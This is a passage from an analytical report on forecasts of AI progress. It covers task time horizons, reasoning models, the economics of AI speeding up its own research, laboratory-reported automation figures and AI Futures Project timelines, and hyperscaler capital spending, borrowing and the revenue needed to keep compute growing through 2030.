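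Perception is improving too. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was hopeless at Pokémon video games. The company's Fable 5 has since finished one in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, which Todd estimates is about human level.

The evidence shows that some progress carries over to hard-to-check work, but not how fast. Suppose the hard-to-check tasks AI can do are one sixteenth as long as the checkable ones, a gap of four doublings. If both lengths double every four months, hard-to-check work always trails by 16 months, and the sceptics' objection amounts to a short delay. If the length of hard-to-check tasks doubles only once a year, it will take four years to reach today's level on checkable work, and by then the length of checkable tasks will have doubled 12 more times if it keeps doubling every four months. METR's older tasks point to the first case and its newer ones perhaps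 to the second, but nobody has timed people on enough long, messy tasks to tell which is right.

### The arrival of reasoning models in 2024

Many observers thought AI progress was stalling in 2024. Bloomberg reported late that year that Orion, the model OpenAI meant to be its next big advance, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and The Information described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an article that discloses that Claude wrote it, recounts both reports and quotes Sutskever's remark that "the age of scaling" was giving way to an "age of wonder and discovery". One suspected cause was a shortage of good new text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's comparison showed it was roughly on trend for its size. People seem to have been disappointed that so much extra compute had produced only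 the usual gain.

By the time these reports appeared, OpenAI had already shown the replacement method, which used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-4o to reason step by step. The resulting model, o1, scored 70% on GPQA Diamond but solved almost none of the problems in FrontierMath. Three months later, in December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of the FrontierMath problems and outscored human experts on GPQA. The same day, *The Wall Street Journal* published an article about OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-5.

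In January 2025, DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a very simple version of the method. Its model learned to reconsider its answers, retrace its steps and weigh several hypotheses without being taught to. The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to four.

Observers had concluded that progress as a whole was slowing because one technique was giving smaller returns, and they were proved wrong within months. Anyone who predicts a stall today for the same reason could be making the same mistake.

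But the episode is weaker evidence for optimism about new methods than it might seem. Researchers had tried to train models to reason before 2023, apparently without success. When each step is unreliable, a long chain of reasoning almost always contains an error, and training can't reinforce correct answers that a model never produces. The method worked once larger pretraining runs had produced models that were right often enough to learn from their successes. It therefore depended on years of rising compute and might have come much later without them. Reasoning models refuted the claim that AI was no longer improving, but their largest gains were in mathematics, science and code, the kind of work where today's sceptics already concede progress.

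### How often new methods arrive

According to 80,000 Hours, a new driver of progress, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, has recently appeared every one or two years. More fundamental advances, such as deep learning itself or the transformer, have come about every ten years. If such events happen at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one within five years is:

P = 1 − e^(−5/g)

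Here g is the average number of years between events.

| | Average gap | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| New driver | 1 year | 99% |
| New driver | 2 years | 92% |
| Fundamental advance | 10 years | 39% |

If the two kinds of event are independent, the chance of at least one of each by 2031 is between 36% and 39%. However, a single new driver might not be enough to maintain the recent rate of improvement. If spending stopped growing, developers would need about two more methods as valuable as the first reasoning models. If a new driver arrives every two years on average, the chance of at least two in five years is 71%, and not every driver would be that valuable.

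The figure for new drivers depends on what one counts as a driver, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Todd names four drivers of recent progress, but two of them, training models to reason and letting them reason for longer, arrived together in o1 and could be counted as one. Better agent scaffolding came from many small improvements, so any single date for it is arbitrary. People also identify drivers in hindsight, from the techniques that worked.

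The figure for fundamental advances rests on even less evidence, since Todd gives only two examples. Two in 20 years fits his rate of one every ten, but the usual 95% confidence interval also includes rates several times higher or lower. The chance of another within five years could be anywhere from 6% to 84%.

We also have no good reason to think the rate of discovery is constant. AI research has far more people and chips than it did ten years ago, which should bring discoveries sooner, but the easiest ones have already been made, so the rest should take longer. If growth in compute and hiring slows around 2030, as many expect, discoveries may slow at the same time, just when developers need them most. Ideas can also take decades to become useful. Deep learning combined insights from the 1970s and 1980s with data and computing power that only became available much later. A breakthrough made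 in 2030 might therefore do little for the models of 2031, and the one that matters most for those models may already be in an obscure paper.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) estimates how hard it is to find learning algorithms as good as the brain's, rather than counting past breakthroughs. He estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 FLOP of useful computation to find them. Human developers had by then used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total. Erdil assumes that each tenfold increase from that amount to the upper limit is equally likely to bring success. A 1,000-fold increase in cumulative compute by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold steps, giving a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make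 up for worse algorithms with more training.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that each tenfold step is equally likely to succeed. Erdil adopts it because nothing better is available, and a different assumption would change the answer severalfold. Still, the estimate shows that a breakthrough of this size by 2030 is plausible but far from certain.

Todd expects new methods because researchers look for the next one when the current one fades, and that reason doesn't depend on any rate. The incentive to look is strong now, when a better method could be worth billions of dollars. Patel says that models need many examples and can't keep learning, and researchers are already working on both weaknesses. People learn messy jobs with a few decades of practice, so the problem must have some solution.

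However, searching for a breakthrough doesn't guarantee finding one by any particular date. Researchers had been looking for better methods for decades when AI was widely considered a dead field in the early 2000s. More effort helps most when the solution is a modest step from existing techniques, as reasoning models were, and when experiments produce results quickly. An improvement in learning on the job might take months of use to detect, so research on it could have the same slow feedback that makes the ability hard to train.

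The search might also find new drivers that don't give models any of the abilities LeCun or Patel think they lack. Because most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, one such driver every two years could still keep the ECI and the time horizon on trend until 2031. The 92% in the table is therefore relevant to whether measured progress continues. The 39% is the better guide to the sceptics' claim, but it overstates the chance of a solution because the next fundamental advance might not address the missing ability.

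### Predictions that failed and predictions still open

Sceptics have often been wrong about what language models would never be able to do. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text explained this. GPT-3.5 got it right some of the time within months, and GPT-4 did so easily. A 2021 report predicted that AI would struggle to acquire common-sense reasoning, but models such as ChatGPT proved this wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*. GPT-4 could also solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a word like "it" refers to. Many researchers in the 2010s had thought that this required real understanding.

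In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were "slop" and would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Frey and Osborne made an older version of the argument about checkable work in an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over. They thought computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency, and would therefore do best where success was easy to measure. Erdil points out that deep learning disproved this reasoning, since nobody writes rules for a language model. Their conclusion has still partly come true, because tasks with measurable success are the easiest to train on. An argument about AI's limits may therefore identify a real weakness even if its reasoning is wrong, so the failure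 of past arguments doesn't refute the current one.

LeCun's prediction about answering a question in words failed, but his predictions about acting in the physical world have held up better. As of October 2026, he could still point out that no car drives itself everywhere and no robot does new chores without training. These are fair tests. If a company passed them with a system built around a language model, that would count against him, but it might instead use a world model of the kind he proposes. He reportedly expects AGI within "several years", so he disagrees more about the method than the date.

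Patel's claim would be wrong if a model without any new way of learning worked at one company for months and improved the way a good new employee does. Sutskever's claim could be tested by about the end of 2028. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 5x a year, developers should by then have models trained with 100 times as much compute as those of late 2025, since growth that large takes just under three years. But a clean test would require training such a model with 2025 methods, and no developer has a reason to do that.

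## The view that AI will speed up its own development

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, writing most of the code at some AI companies and helping to run experiments. Forecasts of a slowdown mostly assume that people do this research, so a company can get more of it only by hiring staff or buying chips. If better AI finds better methods sooner, and those methods produce better AI, progress could speed up even while hiring and spending slow down.

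The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some mean any help that AI gives to AI research, and others mean only research without people, or growth faster than exponential. The paper therefore asks more narrowly whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

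### When the loop sustains itself

Each improvement in methods leads to more capable models, which help with the research for the next improvement. But it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more work to find.

Suppose a developer with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips has just doubled its algorithmic efficiency. Let m be the factor by which the resulting models multiply its research effort, and d the factor by which the effort needed for another doubling has risen. Then:

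time for the next doubling = (d / m) × time for the last doubling

If m is larger than d, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if m is smaller, progress slows. The table shows both cases for a developer that needed 12 months for its first doubling and finds each doubling twice as hard as the one before (d = 2).

| | m = 1.6 | m = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
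| Second | 15 months | 9.6 months |
| Third | 18.8 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 23.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Fifth | 29.3 months | 4.9 months |

AI speeds up research in both cases, since the second doubling would take 24 months without it. So we can't conclude that the loop can sustain itself just because AI is speeding up research. With m = 2.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 60 months in total. No technology can improve without limit in five years, so at some point m has to fall or d has to rise.

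Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as a product of three elasticities:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The condition doesn't require AI to do all the research. A company could replace its whole research staff with AI and still see progress slow, if discoveries became harder faster than its models improved. The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. If AI improves only some of the methods that go into a model, the methods it can't improve will eventually limit how much the model improves.

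Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by treating improvements like infections. His "reproduction number" compares the further progress an improvement leads to with the growing difficulty of research. If the number is above 1, gains compound from one generation of models to the next. In his basic model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Development time also limits the speed. If the number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, an initial gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the company does. Burtsev adds that companies learn from one another, so the loop could sustain itself across the industry even if it didn't within any one company.

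### Why faster staff don't bring equally fast progress

Suppose a researcher spends five days preparing an experiment and analysing the results, and waits another five days while the chips run it. An AI assistant that makes the researcher's own work ten times faster cuts the total from 10 days to 5.5. The researcher finishes experiments 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast assistant could only double the rate. If the chips were already busy around the clock, the company couldn't run more experiments, and would gain only if AI helped it choose or design better ones.

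A common formula in economics is more generous, because it lets people make up for a scarce input by using more of another. In a July note, METR (2026) applies it to researchers who use AI to write code:

U = M^β

In the formula U = M^β, U is the gain in a researcher's output, M is the factor by which AI multiplies the amount of code, and β is the share of working time that went into coding. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's code output per person has risen eightfold. If researchers spent half their time coding, the formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

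Research staff are only one input, however. If labour gets two thirds of the weight in finding better methods and compute gets one third, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, a 2.8x gain in labour doubles the pace at which methods improve. Better methods account for only about 44% of the growth in effective compute when efficiency triples and training compute quadruples each year. An eightfold rise in code would therefore make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

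Forecasters disagree about how much more productive staff would have to become to double the overall pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the figure at about 5x in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He believes the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, implies about 8x. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, or about 40x, which Greenblatt thinks is far too high.

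Nobody knows how much AI actually helps, because most figures come from asking staff. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* collects some early ones. In February 2026, the median estimate from Anthropic's researchers was a 2x gain from Claude Opus 4.6. Their average estimate for Mythos was later 4x. Greenblatt thought the true figure for Mythos was about 1.6x, and METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

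The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. It also reports that the benchmark scores of the company's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

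### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how far AI had automated the work. The figure is a share of the work, not of the resulting progress. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be larger if Claude also helped with the rest.

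Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its software, but this is weak evidence of who decides what to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant test, in which Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choices were better than the researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

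Based on its own measurements, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

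OpenAI has also published its spending on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August (chart reproduced in Willison, 2026). Over about the same months, the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold, though it must have started below 1%. These figures show that researchers find AI worth paying for, but they don't measure how much sooner researchers reach results. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

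Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### How the AI Futures Project's model developed

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the point where AI could replace human programmers. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve in which the first doubling of the horizon took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

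A computational physicist who examined the code objected that this curve makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, so the doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. When a reader ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depended largely on how quickly the doublings shortened, a rate the team had simply set at 10%.

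The forecasters argued that longer tasks require few additional skills, so going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. The critic doubted this, because an amateur can often get through a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. In the model's defence, it used the curve only until AI reached the horizon needed to replace programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and replaced the 10% with a range, but he disagreed with the critic about method.

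In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the old models. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In the new model, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running), and after that its own progress accelerates.

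In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts. They said it was unclear how long the horizon would have to be for AI to replace programmers, and that people disagreed strongly about whether its growth would speed up. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up factor, because a factor of 1 means no help, and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI doubles an engineer's speed today, successive doublings of the remainder would bring the factor to 3, 5 and 9.

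### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, released on 10 November, five days after METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Lifland's median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

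They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
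| Simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The date for research taste is earlier or later depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. The date based on the gain per ECI point depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Davidson's result applies only if better software is enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. The extrapolations of taste, staff productivity and automation are conservative in that they leave out any further speed-up from AI itself.

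For the filtered model, the team runs its model many times with different settings and keeps only the runs that match METR's findings. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. The forecasters convert this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. When they also require the runs to show an acceleration of only 1.2x in May 2026, the date moves later than February 2027, because such runs typically have slower growth.

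The forecasters admit that their model did not predict this. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. Others were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

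This admission makes the February date hard to trust, because the date comes from the few runs that passed the filter, in a model that had just failed a test. Filtering is a sensible correction if the model's settings were wrong but its structure was right. If the structure was also wrong, those runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. The team has looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

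The agreement among the methods is also less convincing than the length of the table suggests, because most of the evidence comes from one company and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

All the dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That assumption could fail, since Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Even without a slowdown, some people who expect rapid progress think the new forecasts are too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in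 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why the loop may not be strong enough yet

Two months before the AI Futures Project's update, Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last (d = 2). They also estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To keep up with the growing difficulty, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

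They then compare this with the recent record. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If that help has since grown to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. A doubling of efficiency would then multiply research effort by about 1.5 (m = 1.5) instead of the required 2. With staff and compute fixed, the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6x gives only 3% per point.

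The authors call this calculation rough, and modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The threshold rises to about 25% if extra compute improves capability only as much as it did in Ho and colleagues' comparison of models within the same family. That comparison may be the better guide because it separates the effect of size from the effect of better methods.

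The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. The gain per point has probably risen, and one of the AI Futures Project's methods gets its 2027 dates by extending that rise. So the calculation and the forecasts disagree more about how fast the gain per point will grow than about the present. METR's estimate doesn't settle this, because AI can make progress 1.7 times as fast without making the loop self-sustaining. Two of the authors say in their note for METR that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

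Limited compute could keep the loop from getting stronger. If experiments and AI labour can't replace each other, a company with ten times as much AI labour and the same number of chips would discover little more than before. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well one can replace the other was inconclusive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes an intermediate case, in which four times as much research compute doubles the pace of research at a given level of AI. He also assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between the automation of coding and AI that surpasses human scientists. In his example, this takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. These numbers illustrate how suddenly a loop could speed up, but Gan chose them for a scenario rather than estimating them from data.

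AI could ease the shortage of compute by choosing better experiments, which is why the AI Futures Project focuses so much on research taste. If half of a company's experiments are wasted and AI can identify them in advance, the same chips produce twice as many useful results. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that finding.

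Even excellent new methods may need larger training runs to produce gains, as they seem to have needed in the past. If so, a company that automated its research but stopped adding chips would soon stop making progress. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they might find different ones if it stopped. Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation, partly because it works more slowly.

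AI may also be best at research that matters less. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the lowest branches. One test case is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people cut the training time 33-fold over 82 steps. Each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that six AI models made only small contributions when METR gave them up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record.

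Naam finds short task lengths in ordinary work at OpenAI and Google, which is evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But the two sides are partly describing different companies. The November forecasts depend mainly on Anthropic, while Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

The loop could also speed up progress in only some areas. AI research contains many tasks with quick, measurable results, such as making a training program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate on these tasks, and on mathematics and software, well before AI improves at work that is hard to check. The faster progress could still spread to other work if AI, while searching for better benchmark scores, came across a way for models to keep learning on the job, the ability Patel considers missing.

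## Whether spending, chips and electricity can keep growing

Even if AI systems come to do most of the research, they will still need chips and electricity, and somebody will have to pay for both. If spending and the use of chips and electricity keep growing at their present rates, each would reach a limit between about 2027 and 2030. A rich enough industry could push most of these limits back, but only by building power plants and factories, which takes years.

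### Capital spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on buildings, machines and other things that last. Much of the money for AI data centres passes through Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capex by these four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, about $200 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and about $140 billion at Meta.

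The big tech companies have so far promised to spend more in 2027 without giving figures. Fitzgerald considers a combined trillion dollars likely, and Bank of America's estimate is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* extends the series to 2030 with analysts' average forecasts. Its totals are slightly higher than the four companies' own plans. The last column below estimates the computing power this spending buys, assuming that AI chips keep the same share of capex and that each dollar spent on them buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before.

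| Year | Capex | Growth in capex | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | 2.6x |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% | 2.8x |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | 42% | 2.1x |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | 9% | 1.6x |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | −8% | 1.4x |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | 9% | 1.6x |

The growth estimates for 2025 and 2026 are close to the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI has measured from chip sales, so the method seems sound. If the analysts are right, growth will average about 1.5x a year from 2028 to 2030. Nesov and 80,000 Hours estimated the same rate for a slowdown using other methods.

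But analysts have recently been far too cautious. Their average forecast for 2026 rose by half in six months, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Since they had to revise even the current year's forecast this much, their flat forecast for 2028 to 2030 is weak evidence of a plateau. The flatness probably reflects the lack of company guidance for those years.

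The 1.49x annual rate for chips also holds over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which works out to 1.49x a year over nine years.

### How much of the money is borrowed

Until 2026 the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that capex took 41% of their operating cash flow in 2023, and that the investment bank Jefferies expected it to take 92% in 2026. Epoch AI calculated that capex at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow about 23%. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable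 to fund their AI buildout* reports that, on Epoch's figures, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

Fitzgerald finds that free cash flow was negative that quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Over the preceding twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Their businesses therefore generated enough cash to pay for the past year's data centres, but left little to fund another year of growth in spending.

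Alphabet has changed the most. Its cash shortfall was $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first in its 22 years as a public company, and $9.1 billion in the third (The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026)). In the third quarter it also borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The $41.1 billion it raised was more than four times that quarter's shortfall, presumably to prepare for 2027.

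According to LaC News24, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The four alone spent more than $515 billion on capex over the same months, so the bonds equaled at most about 42% of that spending, and some of the bond money will have gone elsewhere. Bank of America estimates that capex will exceed cash flow by $163 billion in 2027, which means that outside money would pay for about 14% of capex.

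These figures leave out some borrowing. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. Other investors put up the other $33 billion or so, and Meta takes on years of rent instead of debt.

The need for outside money grows quickly once capex has overtaken cash flow. If both are $730 billion in 2026, and capex keeps growing at 70% a year and cash flow at 23%, outside investors would have to supply 28% of capex in 2027, 48% in 2028 and 62% in 2029. The 2027 share is about $340 billion, which looks feasible, since Goldman Sachs expects the companies to borrow another $400 billion that year. The 2029 share is $2.2 trillion. If outside investors supplied nothing, capex could grow only as fast as cash flow, and the computing power it buys would grow about 1.8x a year.

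Cash flow could also grow faster than 23%. Google's cloud division doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter and tripled its operating profit, and Amazon expects its cloud division to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. However, the older businesses that pay for most of the construction are slowing. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Amazon's online stores grew only 2% and that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters. Part of the cloud revenue also comes from AI developers who rent computing power with investors' money, so it would shrink if those investors lost confidence.

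### The revenue that another tenfold step would need

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). Together they spend about $90 billion a year, while all the companies selling the most advanced models earn about $100 billion. Compute alone therefore uses nearly all the revenue, and investors cover most other costs.

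To have ten times as much compute in two years, these developers would need to grow it about 3.2x a year. If the price of computing falls as fast as chip performance improves, it will have fallen by a factor of 2.2 by then, and ten times as much compute will cost 4.5 times as much. The table also covers a further tenfold increase. Compute takes 90% of revenue in one row, as it does now, and only 50% in the other, which would leave room for staff, other costs and perhaps a profit.

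| | Late 2026 | Late 2028 (10x compute) | Late 2030 (100x compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of compute | $90 billion | $405 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Revenue needed if compute takes 90% | $100 billion | $450 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Revenue needed if compute takes 50% | | $810 billion | $3.6 trillion |

AI developers' revenue would have to grow 2.1x to 2.8x a year to pay for the step to 2028. It tripled in 2024 and has grown faster since, so this step requires slower growth than the recent trend. By 2028, the developers' combined revenue would be about the same as Alphabet's is now (some $500 billion a year) or somewhat higher. The second step would require four to seven times Alphabet's current revenue, or about 2% to 4% of the world economy.

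The figures could easily be too low, because buildings and electricity do not get cheaper as chips improve, and owners of scarce chips can raise their rents. Still, they support Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic which concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. If money does become the limit, that will more likely happen during the second step, from 2028 onwards.

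The owners of the hardware are in a harder position because they have already spent the money. A dollar of equipment that lasts six years has to bring in about 23 cents a year to repay the investment with 10% interest. For the $1.2 trillion of capex in 2025 and 2026, that comes to about $275 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. The true figure for the hardware is lower, since some of the money went into buildings, which last longer. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia has put the revenue needed to justify the spending at $600 billion a year. Direct AI revenue, at about $100 billion, is well below both figures. The companies also gain from using AI in their own search and advertising, which neither figure includes, but the investment pays off only if revenue keeps multiplying.

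### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Investors have begun to doubt that spending will keep growing. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October, the day after it reported its cash shortfall. A wider fall followed on 5 November, when the Nasdaq index dropped 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia alone lost almost $450 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). A fund that tracks chipmakers fell 12%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to the American midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. IBTimes UK also names rising interest rates, a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and the fear that companies' debt was growing faster than their revenue.

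Share prices looked set for a partial recovery the next morning. A one-day fall in share prices affects construction less than it affects shareholders, because companies have already committed so much of the money. By the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capex for 2026, and to another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

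The four companies had confirmed their spending plans shortly before the fall, so the plans don't reflect any reaction to it. The first good evidence of how they reacted will be the guidance they give with their next results, early in 2027. A long slump would matter more than a sudden drop. Alphabet now sells shares to help fund its expansion, and at a lower share price it has to sell more of the company to buy the same number of chips.

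### Chip production

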